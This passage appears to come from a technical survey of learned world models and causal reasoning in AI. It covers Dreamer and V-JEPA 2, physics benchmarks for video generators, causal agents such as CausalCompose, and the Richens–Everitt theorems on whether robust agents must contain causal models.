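Zhu separates simulators that predict future observations, such as images, from those that predict a compressed description of them. The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, use compressed descriptions. They learn in a cycle:

1. An encoder turns each image into a short code, z_t.
2. A recurrent network updates a running memory, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), where a is the action.
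3. Another part of the network predicts z_t from h_t alone, without the image. Training brings this prediction and the real code closer together.
4. Further parts learn to reconstruct the image and to predict the reward from h_t and z_t.
5. The program runs the model forward for about 15 steps without any images, feeding the predicted codes back in.
6. It trains a policy to choose the actions that earn the most predicted reward in these simulated sequences.
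7. The policy acts in the real environment, and the results join the training data.

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns to predict only the quantities it needs for planning. MuZero reached superhuman play in several games without being given the rules, but its internal state doesn't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

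The last step of Dreamer's cycle, in which the agent acts in the actual environment, matters most for unfamiliar situations. A policy trained inside a model tends to find actions whose rewards the model overestimates. When the agent tries those actions in the environment, it collects data that correct these overestimates. But this corrects the model only where the agent goes, so it may still be wrong about an environment the agent has never visited.

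### V-JEPA 2 and Genie 3

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) is a joint-embedding model, like LeJEPA. It first trains on more than a million hours of video, with no action data. The network predicts the embedding of large hidden parts of each video from the visible parts. It doesn't have to predict unimportant details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

In the second stage, Meta's researchers froze the encoder and used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a new predictor. It takes the embedding of the current image, the position of the robot's arm and an action, and predicts the embedding of the next image. To plan, the robot receives a picture of the goal, and a program searches for the actions a₁, …, a_T that minimise

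distance( predicted embedding after a₁, …, a_T , embedding of the goal picture )

The robot takes the first action, then plans again from the new image. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects this way, although none of the training data came from those laboratories. This is a real but modest change of domain, because the arms and tasks were of familiar kinds.

Google DeepMind's Genie 3, also from 2025, generates a world from a text description and draws it frame by frame as a user moves around. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes current video generators as "stateless", unlike models that keep an explicit state, such as Dreamer's h_t. Earlier frames can provide the information that a state would hold, but only while the generator can still access them. Something that has been out of sight for longer than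 that may look different when the user returns to it.

### Why conditioning on an action is not always intervening

All these models predict what follows an action, but the answer depends on why someone took the action. Consider again the drivers in silent video who brake when they hear a siren. Suppose an ambulance is nearby 1% of the time, and drivers brake in 90% of those moments and 5% of the others. Among the moments when a driver is braking, an ambulance is nearby in

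0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495) ≈ 15%

A model that learns from these videos will predict an ambulance 15% of the time after braking. If a program makes the car brake for no reason, the true probability of an ambulance is still 1%.

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give a pair of formulas for expected rewards that apply equally to any outcome y:

P(y | s, a) = Σ_u P(y | s, a, u) P(u | s, a)

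P(y | s, do(a)) = Σ_u P(y | s, a, u) P(u | s)

Here s is what the model observes, a is the action and u is the hidden cause. Only the last factor differs, because an action is evidence about a person's reasons only if that person chose it, rather than having it imposed from outside.

A related mistake can occur when nothing is hidden. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by imitating a person. Its camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. People usually brake for more than an instant, so the light is already on in most frames where the driver is braking. The network can therefore match the recordings well by braking when the light is on, even if it ignores pedestrians in the road. When the network drives by itself, the light stays off until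 it brakes, so it never starts to brake. The network drives better with the dashboard covered, even though it has less information.

To fix this, they train a policy that can work with any subset of the inputs, then find the right subset by driving with the policy or asking an expert.

Dreamer largely avoids the hidden-cause problem because its policy chooses actions from the same images that the model receives. V-JEPA 2's planner is more exposed to this problem because people operated the robots in its recordings and may have seen things the camera missed. The original Genie learned from videos with no recorded actions. It inferred a code for what changed between frames, which could include changes that the player didn't cause.

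### Simple physics inside and outside the training range

Even without hidden causes, a simulator might fail to learn the rules of motion. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators from scratch on videos of simulated balls that moved at a constant speed, collided, or fell in an arc. The generators received the first three frames, which are enough to work out each ball's velocity, and produced the rest.

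For constant motion, a network with 310 million parameters and three million training videos had an average velocity error of 0.012 on speeds and sizes inside the training range. This is nearly as low as the 0.010 error from measuring velocity in the true videos. Outside the training range, the network's error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably reduce this kind of error. For a smaller network, it was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million.

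As with the predicted planetary orbits, high accuracy on familiar data did not show that the networks had learned the law. They seemed to copy the nearest training example instead. One network was trained only on videos of fast balls, half of them mirrored so that the balls moved in both directions. When given a slow ball moving right, it sometimes made the ball reverse direction partway through. Another network, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a square. Kang and colleagues found no exceptions to this pattern in 1,400 tests.

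The network handled missing speeds within the training range better than speeds outside it. When the training data left out nearly all medium speeds, the predicted speeds of medium-speed balls drifted towards fast or slow. When the gap was smaller, the network predicted the missing speeds correctly.

Models did best on new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues built each scene from four of eight object types, such as jars, bars and balls, which allows 70 combinations. People judged whether the generated videos broke the laws of physics.

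| Combinations in training | Network | Abnormal videos, familiar combinations | Abnormal videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Large | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | Large | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | Large | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | Small | 3% | 24% |

Each combination came with 100,000 videos, so training on more combinations also meant training on more videos. The improvement probably came from the variety, since the extra videos didn't improve predictions for familiar combinations.

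The failure outside the training range is weaker evidence against these models than it seems, because many rules fit the motion of balls at familiar speeds but give different predictions for faster ones. Causal knowledge alone wouldn't identify the right rule, just as knowing that altitude affects temperature isn't enough to work out the temperature at 8,000 metres from stations below 3,000. These networks were also small and had learned about motion from no other data, so their error rates are weak evidence about current video generators.

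### Real films and real accidents

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark built from films of real experiments. A video model continues each film, and a program compares where, when and how much things move in the continuation with what happened in the experiment. The models tested did badly, and those that made the most realistic-looking videos were not the best at physics. IntPhys 2, a Meta benchmark from the same year, tests whether models can tell possible scenes from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. Most models scored near chance, while people were almost perfect.

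Scores have since risen. Supreeth and Mehta's *CausalPhysics* reports 46.8 on Physics-IQ for a network that learns a causal graph from video, against 31.8 for V-JEPA 2 and 24.1 for OpenAI's Sora. But the network also has built-in conservation laws and uses features from a language model, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the graph. The video generators in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier.

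In *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (November 2026) tested newer video generators on messier events. They collected 1,487 videos of accidents, such as falls and cooking mistakes, and cut each one at the moment the accident became unavoidable. The generators then produced the continuation. In some runs, the generators also received a written warning of what was about to go wrong, which a separate vision-and-language model wrote using only the footage before the cut. The table shows how people judged the results on a subset of the videos.

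| Generator | Same event as in reality, without → with warning | Physically realistic, without → with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wan-2.7 | 14.0% → 62.2% | 45.3% → 57.4% |
| Cosmos3-Super | 10.0% → 16.2% | 33.3% → 43.2% |
| PixVerse | 8.3% → 9.3% | 23.2% → 22.9% |
| Wan-VACE | 6.8% → 19.4% | 21.2% → 7.7% |

Without a warning, the generators mostly showed ordinary activity continuing. In one example, the routine movement beside a table continued, and the backward fall appeared only with the warning. Peddi and colleagues attribute this to the training footage, in which things usually go as planned. Wan-2.7 could often show the accident once the text described it, so its main weakness was in predicting events rather than depicting them. (The 62.2% is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 46–78%.) The warning made Wan-VACE more likely to show the right event but made the physics worse.

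The test may somewhat understate the generators' ability, because Cosmos3-Super receives only the last five frames before the cut, about a fifth of a second, which may not be enough to predict a fall. Accidents are also rare in training data rather than absent from it, so this is a test of unusual events more than of new ones.

Peddi and colleagues also used an AI judge to score the whole collection, but its verdicts agreed with people's barely more than expected by chance. It put Wan-2.7's success with warnings at 13.2%, while people put it at 62.2%. Automated scores for this kind of video need a human check before anyone relies on them.

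### Adding a causal layer to a simulator

If ordinary training leaves these weaknesses, perhaps a built-in causal structure would help. Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, inserted a causal layer between the encoder and the part that predicts the next state. The layer rewrites the code as a set of variables linked by a learned matrix of causal strengths, A. During training, a penalty pushes the matrix towards a graph without cycles:

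trace(exp(A ∘ A)) − d

Here A ∘ A squares every entry of A, and d is the number of variables. The expression is zero only if no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself.

To test counterfactuals, the researchers changed one quantity in a simulated scene, such as an object's position, and reran the simulator. The model had to pick the resulting scene from a list of candidates. They tried the layer on eight models in each of four environments. The table shows the percentage of correct picks without and then with the layer, for some of the best and worst results.

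| Environment and model | Counterfactual | Ordinary, one step ahead | Ordinary, ten steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-body gravity, graph network | 11.0 → 41.0 | 98.0 → 99.0 | 7.0 → 5.0 |
| 2D shapes, graph network | 33.0 → 54.8 | 94.4 → 95.7 | 17.1 → 20.8 |
| Chemistry, modular network | 13.1 → 27.5 | 99.5 → 16.0 | 30.5 → 3.8 |
| Chemistry, autoencoder | 52.6 → 35.9 | 99.9 → 99.9 | 99.9 → 99.3 |

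The counterfactual score rose in 21 of the 32 pairs, fell in ten and stayed the same in one. The score for ordinary prediction ten steps ahead fell in 19. Ding and colleagues describe ordinary performance as competitive and advise choosing the layer case by case. The advice is sound, but "competitive" overstates the performance of a model that drops from 99.5% to 16%.

Most of the gain may come from the new training procedure rather than the causal layer. In a follow-up on the gravity task, a graph network scored 11.5% on counterfactuals with ordinary training and 31.0% with the full method. With the new training procedure but the causal layer bypassed, it still scored 27.7%, a gain more than four-fifths as large as the full method's. The full method also uses the simulator's true state during training to fix the meaning of its variables, and someone working from real video wouldn't have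 that information.

Graph networks represent a scene as objects and compute how each object affects the others. This structure also helped in some environments but not in others. With the same type of training and no causal layer, a graph network predicted 2D shapes ten steps ahead with 96% accuracy, compared with 28% for an autoencoder. On 3D cubes, the graph network was slightly less accurate than the autoencoder (5.5% against 7.4%) and was also worse at counterfactuals.

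### Causal models for language agents

Song and Cai (2027, released October 2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, study language-model agents that work with several connected systems, such as a shop's payment and delivery services. Their method, CausalCompose, records which actions in one system lead to changes in another and builds a causal graph from the results. When the agent proposes an action, CausalCompose uses the graph to check the action's prerequisites and predict its effects. It sends the action back for revision if it finds a problem, and once an action has run, it compares the predicted effects with the actual ones.

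In Song and Cai's theory, a predictor that ignores a hidden factor like the siren makes larger errors when the agent acts. In a linear model, the extra squared error grows with γ², where γ is the strength of the hidden factor's effect on the outcome. Simulation results were consistent with this. With γ = 1, the ordinary predictor's error was 16.3, compared with 0.040 for a causal model. With γ = 0, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.043 and 0.040. The causal model's advantage also halved when the agent's recorded action revealed more about the hidden factor. The causal model was given the true graph, so these results don't account for the difficulty of discovering it.

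Song and Cai then measured how many tasks agents completed in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and in the retail and airline parts of τ-bench, a customer-service test.

| Method | ALFWorld | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| World model from recorded sequences | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| World model from correlations | 35.1% | 43.9% | 21.9% |
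| True causal structure | 42.5% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| CausalCompose | 49.6% | 54.9% | 39.1% |

CausalCompose did best in every test, even though it had to discover the structure. In retail, knowing the true structure was enough to achieve most of CausalCompose's gain over an agent with no world model. This knowledge helped less in the airline tasks, and in ALFWorld it let the agent complete only one more of the 134 tasks. CausalCompose's extra success in those two tests probably comes largely from its checking and feedback, which might also help an agent that used a simple list of prerequisites.

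Presentation also mattered a great deal. In one τ-bench experiment, reminding the agent of its current goal raised success from 45% to 75% with the true graph and from 45% to 60% with the discovered one, although neither graph changed. On API-Bank, a test of tool use, success rates were too low to be of much practical use: 3.6% with the ordinary world model, 4.6% with the discovered structure and 5.7% with the true structure.

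Many of the retail percentages are exact multiples of 1/21, which suggests that some methods were tested on only 21 tasks. One task would then change a score by almost five percentage points, more than the gap between the scores for CausalCompose and the true structure. Song and Cai warn against reading the results as precise rankings.

The guarantee for discovering the graph also has a gap, because the theorem covers missing links but not false ones. In the formal version, the method keeps a link if at least one trial supports it. Suppose there are ten true links and each trial has a 20% chance of revealing the one it tests. By the paper's bound, 27 trials per link are enough to find all ten with at least 95% probability. But if an unrelated pair of systems appears linked by coincidence in 5% of trials, 27 trials will produce a false link about 75% of the time. In practice the program also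 checks timing and direction, and in one test on 140 recorded runs it recovered the graph perfectly.

### More structure or more varied data?

The opinion paper *How Can Causal AI Benefit World Models?* calls the move to causal modelling "a necessary leap". *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024) recommends combining learned models with explicit physics simulators, arguing that more data alone hasn't produced reliable physical laws. It cites Kang and colleagues for failures both on new combinations and outside the training range, but this overstates the problem with new combinations, where more varied training data cut the share of abnormal videos from 67% to 10%. Explicit simulators have a clear advantage when the equations are known, because those equations still apply at speeds that no training video contains.

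Few environments have known equations. For the rest, the best argument for scale is *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), in which Alibaba's Qwen Team trained language models on more than ten million records of programs at work in seven kinds of environment, including search engines, computer terminals and Android phones. The models read what has happened so far and the next action, reason at length, and write the environment's response. They did this better than existing leading models, and agents that practised in the simulations improved more than agents that trained only in real environments.

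The Qwen Team call their test entirely out-of-distribution because its records come from separate benchmarks and other companies' models. But the test covers the same seven kinds of environment as the training data, so it doesn't show how the simulator would handle a new kind. Users can also describe unusual conditions in words. In one example, the instructions say that the computer has only 2 GB of free disk space, that installing a large program will fail, and what error message will appear. Following such instructions is useful for training agents, but it isn't evidence that the simulator could have predicted the failure without being told.

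The choice between causal structure and scale depends mainly on where the data come from. When a program chose the actions and the records contain everything it based them on, there are no hidden reasons to correct for, so a causal graph adds little to a good predictor and money is probably better spent on more varied data. But records of human behaviour often omit things that people acted on. With a million more hours of silent driving video, a model would still put the chance of an ambulance after braking at 15%. Recording the sound would let it learn to distinguish braking for a siren from braking for other reasons.

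## Must an agent that copes with many shifts have learned a causal model?

Causal structure helped some simulators and language agents and did little for others, but none of those systems had to cope with every possible change in their environment. Richens and Everitt studied what an agent would need to do that. They proved that if an agent does well enough under a large enough set of shifts, we can calculate a causal model of its environment from its choices alone. The result holds however the agent was designed and trained.

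### Low regret under every shift

In their setting, an agent makes one decision, perhaps after observing part of its environment, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is the best policy's expected utility minus its own. The shifts are *local interventions*, which change a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, for instance by fixing its value, adding a constant to it or swapping 0 and 1. A shift can also be a mixture, in which one intervention happens with probability p and a different one otherwise.

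The theorem concerns the variables that affect the utility, directly or indirectly. In almost all environments, the optimal policies for all these shifts determine the causal graph over those variables and the probability of each variable given its causal parents. As in the causal hierarchy theorem, "almost all" excludes only finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects how widely the utility varies but never its average.

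Real agents make mistakes, so a second theorem allows regret of up to δ under each shift. The model we calculate is then approximate, and for small δ its worst-case error grows in proportion to δ. It may leave out weak causal links, but it won't contain false ones.

Conversely, someone with the causal model can calculate an optimal policy for any soft intervention and any utility that depends on the model's variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret is proportionally small.

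The theorems rest on four main assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't change anything else that affects the utility. This fits most prediction tasks but not a robot that moves objects. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this restriction. According to Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Ceriscioli and Mohan did so in 2025, for sequences of decisions.
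- The best policy depends on the distribution of the environment. If one policy were best everywhere, an agent could follow it without knowing anything.
- The model includes every common cause of its variables, though the agent needn't observe them.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred. Coping with unknown shifts is harder, so an agent that can do that must have at least as much causal knowledge.

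Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To assess these patients well from the first day, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

The proof works by mixing interventions until the agent's decision changes. Let X and Y each be 0 or 1. An agent must guess Y without observing anything, and earns 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. We know this reward rule, but not whether X affects Y. Let q be the probability that Y = 1 under do(X = 1).

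We tell the agent that do(X = 1) will happen with probability p, and do(Y = 0) otherwise. Y can be 1 only if do(X = 1) happens, so the probability that Y = 1 is pq, where q is the probability that Y = 1 under do(X = 1). A perfect agent guesses Y = 0 when p is small and switches to Y = 1 when pq exceeds 0.5. If it switches at p = 0.625, then q = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

Next we replace do(X = 1) with do(X = 0). If Y is then usually 0, the agent will guess 0 for every p, so we have to mix in do(Y = 1) instead. The table shows one possible set of results.

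| With probability p | Otherwise | Switch at p = | Probability of Y = 1 in the first case |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(X = 1) | do(Y = 0) | 0.625 | 0.8 |
| do(X = 0) | do(Y = 1) | 0.714 | 0.3 |
| No intervention | do(Y = 0) | 0.833 | 0.6 |

The first two rows show that X affects Y. Y can't also affect X, because the theorem's graphs have no cycles. If x is the usual probability that X = 1, the third row gives 0.8x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.6, so x = 0.6, which completes the causal model. The agent never saw X and got no reward for predicting it, but its guesses about Y were enough to work out how often X occurs. For longer chains of causes, the proof works backwards from the utility, one variable at a time.

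Now suppose the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05. Guessing 1 earns pq on average and guessing 0 earns 1 − pq, so the agent may make either guess when these differ by at most 0.05. If q is 0.8, the agent can switch guesses anywhere between p = 0.594 and p = 0.656, and our estimate of q will be between 0.76 and 0.84. Halving the regret roughly halves this error. If X changed the probability of Y by only 0.02, we couldn't detect the link.

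Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables. Even when the agent's regret could be as high as 30% of the difference in value between its two options, the method found the right direction of causation about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They simulated the agents rather than training them, using a program that calculated the best decision from the true model and chose at random whenever the worse option was within the regret limit. The experiment therefore tests the extraction method, but not whether training produces agents like these.

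The theorem also implies that an algorithm can learn a low-regret policy for every shift only if its training data determine the causal model, because we could calculate the model from the policies. Observational data from one domain almost never determine it. Unlabelled inputs from the new domains can help. For example, if the distribution of the inputs changes after an intervention on the label, the label must affect the inputs.

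### Agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar theorem for agents that pursue many different goals in one unchanging environment, such as a robot in a single kitchen. Here, a world model is a next-state predictor. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. P is the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state.

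A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. It can also offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". An agent has a failure rate of d if its chance of achieving each goal of depth up to n is at least 1 − d times the best possible chance. From such an agent's choices, we can estimate every P with an error of at most

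√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

With P = 0.5, n = 100 and d = 0.1, this is about 0.075.

To see how the extraction works, suppose that a robot's attempts to pick up a wet glass succeed 70% of the time. We give it a goal with two alternatives: make ten attempts with at most r successes, or make ten attempts with more than r. It has to commit to one of them with its first action. When r is 6, "more than six" has a 65% chance, so a perfect agent chooses that. When r is 7, "at most seven" has a 62% chance, so it switches. The switch tells us that the success rate is between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more attempts would narrow the range. (Each attempt counts as two sub-goals, one for taking the action and one for its result.)

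This also applies to unreliable agents. The formula still gives an error of 0.075 for an agent that maintains a failure rate of 90% on goals of depth about 890. An agent needs accurate information about its environment to achieve even a tenth of the best possible success on goals that long.

The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Suppose one way of gripping the glass succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%. An agent that gets a single attempt should use the first grip, and it should make the same choice if the rates are 20% and 10%. It needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues proved that we can learn nothing about the value of any single transition probability from even a perfect agent of this kind. Goals with repeated attempts are different because the agent must compare a probability with a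 number.

The extraction was tested on agents trained on records of random actions in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents with more training data could handle deeper goals, and the error in the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the formula. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of the agents. The extraction still worked because their average failure rate was low.

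Pursuing many goals in one environment requires less causal knowledge than coping with changes to that environment. Suppose every press of a button tosses the coins X and Y from the earlier example. An agent can plan its presses perfectly without knowing which coin affects the other, but it needs to know this if someone holds X at 0.

### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. The result now requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives always achieves at least half the best possible success, and we can learn nothing from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker, with an error of up to about 0.12 when P = 0.5,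 the failure rate is 0.1 and goals have depth 101.

For agents that don't act at random, Cifuentes found simpler goals that give more precise estimates, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the success rate is 0.2, a perfect agent prefers seven failures in a row (a 21% chance) to a single success (20%), but prefers a single success to eight failures in a row (17%). These two choices alone show that the success rate is between about 0.19 and 0.20.

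The extension to hidden states is less impressive than it sounds. It covers even an environment in which every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no time limit. The agent can move at random until it reaches the right state, and its only real decision is which alternative to choose at the start. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent may achieve one without being able to tell. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal in this environment without knowing any of the transition probabilities.

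No real agent is likely to keep its failure rate low on every goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) therefore requires only a low average failure rate over a specified set of goals, and allows the agent to make random choices. Deeper goals still improve the estimates, but the guaranteed average error never falls below the average failure rate. If that rate is 5%, we can't guarantee an average error below 0.05, however deep the goals are.

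For hidden states, Nayebi uses bets about what the agent will observe after a given series of actions. An agent with low average regret must bet correctly whenever the odds are clearly uneven. But it should make the same bet whether the event has a 60% or a 90% chance, so simple bets don't reveal the probability. We can find the probability by having the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds, and seeing where it switches.

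Like experiments, these results cover interventions but not, in general, counterfactuals. Nayebi notes an exception for environments in which nothing is random.

Yamin and colleagues removed another assumption, that the agent knows which domain it is in. Suppose a delivery robot always reaches the same junction in two buildings, and should turn left in one and right in the other. If its expected loss in each building is at most a tenth of the loss from a wrong turn, we can identify the building from the robot's memory at the junction at least 90% of the time.

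A single stored bit would be enough for that. To show that the memory also determines how the building responds to actions, Yamin and colleagues add goals that test one-step predictions, and assume that the memory can predict their values. This assumption already contains most of the conclusion, because the value of each such goal is itself a prediction about the next state.

*Robust Agents* and its successors cover what an agent needs to cope with many shifts. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) shows how an agent that already has a causal model can plan when it doesn't know which shift has occurred. It can track the probability of each combination of state and domain, and use those probabilities to plan.

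### Is the model inside the agent?

The theorems show that we can calculate a model from the agent's policy but, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show that the agent uses this model to make its decisions. The agent in the guessing game could just store the switching points 0.625, 0.714 and 0.833. It would have the same information as the causal model, but it might have no internal variable for X. It also couldn't use the information for a new purpose without first doing the calculation that we did.

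The extraction method is less likely than a flexible probe to supply the knowledge attributed to the agent, because Richens and colleagues use the same procedure for every agent and environment their theorem covers, and they don't train it on the true transition probabilities. It also needs only the agent's choices, so it works on a system whose internal activations are secret. However, an agent might have an accurate model but plan badly with it, and then a probe could find knowledge that the agent's choices don't show.

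Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, and that this removes a key reason for training agents without an explicit world model. The first claim follows from the theorem if a model that we can calculate from the policy counts as a world model. The second is more doubtful, because even if every successful agent has to acquire the same information, trial-and-error training might still be the easiest way to acquire it.

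### Does the theorem assume its conclusion?

An agent that does well under every intervention must have information about what interventions do, and a causal model summarises that information. Richens and Everitt may therefore seem to assume their conclusion.

They reply that their agents only have to choose a good decision for each shift, with one fixed utility, which is much less than answering every causal question. Proving that answering every causal question requires a causal model would be trivial, because the full set of answers *is* a causal model. In the guessing game, we saw only a series of zeros and ones about Y, yet they determined the distribution of X.

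The theorem also does not assume that agents reason causally. Earlier work asked what causal knowledge is necessary for transporting results between domains when all background assumptions are causal. Neural networks can rely on many other regularities, but the theorem shows that these are not enough for good decisions in new domains if the agent has to cope with all local interventions.

This answers the charge of triviality well, but the conclusion still depends heavily on how many shifts the agent can handle. The switch at 0.625 is informative only because we assumed the agent responds correctly to every value of p. A mixture of two interventions with precisely known odds is more a way to measure the agent than a realistic example of the changes a hospital or a robot would meet.

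The proof uses only the policy that the agent ends up with in each domain, regardless of how the agent arrived at it. In one of Richens and Everitt's examples, a doctor finds the best use of a painkiller for each new group of patients by trial and error. We could extract a causal model of the patients' diseases from this doctor's policies, but the doctor might have started each time with no causal knowledge and learned what to do from the new patients. The claim that an agent must already have a causal model therefore applies only to agents that cope without retraining, and Richens and Everitt limit their main conclusion to such agents.

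Richens and colleagues make a similar charge of circularity against activation interventions. They argue that requiring a network to respond consistently to edits of its internal world model amounts to assuming that it has a causal one. This seems unfair to the Othello experiments, which measured whether the predicted moves changed to match the edited board instead of assuming that they would. The experiments could have found that the moves didn't change.

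### The good regulator theorem

The new theorems are a more careful version of the idea behind Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem. According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby considered agents that make their environment as predictable as possible, and interpreted such an agent's policy as a model in which the action taken in each state represents that state.

But such a model can be trivial. If a hut in Antarctica is always too cold, the best controller for its heater may simply leave the heater on full power. That controller counts as a model under Conant and Ashby's interpretation, but it contains no information about the weather or the hut.

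The newer theorems exclude such cases by making the tasks more demanding. Richens and Everitt require that no single policy is best under every distribution, and Richens and colleagues require the agent to succeed at goals with several steps. For hidden states, Nayebi requires a set of bets in which each of the two answers is sometimes clearly right, so that an agent can't do well by always giving the same one.

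### Systems that face only some shifts

Real systems have to cope with only a limited set of changes, and the theorems then imply much less. Suppose the agent in the guessing game faces only do(X = 1) and do(X = 0), with no mixtures. If it always makes the best guess, and guesses 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, we can conclude that X affects Y, but not by how much. If Y were usually 1 in both cases, the agent could guess 1 every time without knowing anything about X. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

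The theorems are therefore consistent with the success of models that used every available correlation on real data, where the shifts were often mild. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a smaller set of shifts will still have some causal knowledge, but the theorems don't establish how much.

For someone deploying a system, the theorem is more useful as a warning. If several causal models fit the training data and they require different decisions under some shift, no training method can guarantee low regret under that shift for all of them. We can't work out from the theorem how likely the shift is, so we still have to judge from the application whether that shift matters.

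Richens and colleagues also hope to use the extraction method for safety, by recovering a capable agent's world model and checking the agent's plans against that model. This could help in fields where AI systems' abilities exceed human understanding. The size of real environments is an obstacle. The researchers' test environment, with 20 states and five actions, had 2,000 transition probabilities to estimate, while an environment with just 30 yes-or-no variables has over a billion states.

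Rare events are a second obstacle. With goals of depth 100 and a failure rate of 0.1, if an action causes an accident once in a thousand attempts, the error in the estimated probability can be nearly five times the true probability. An agent could meet the theorem's standard of competence without learning that the accident is possible, and a safety check based on the extracted model could also miss it.
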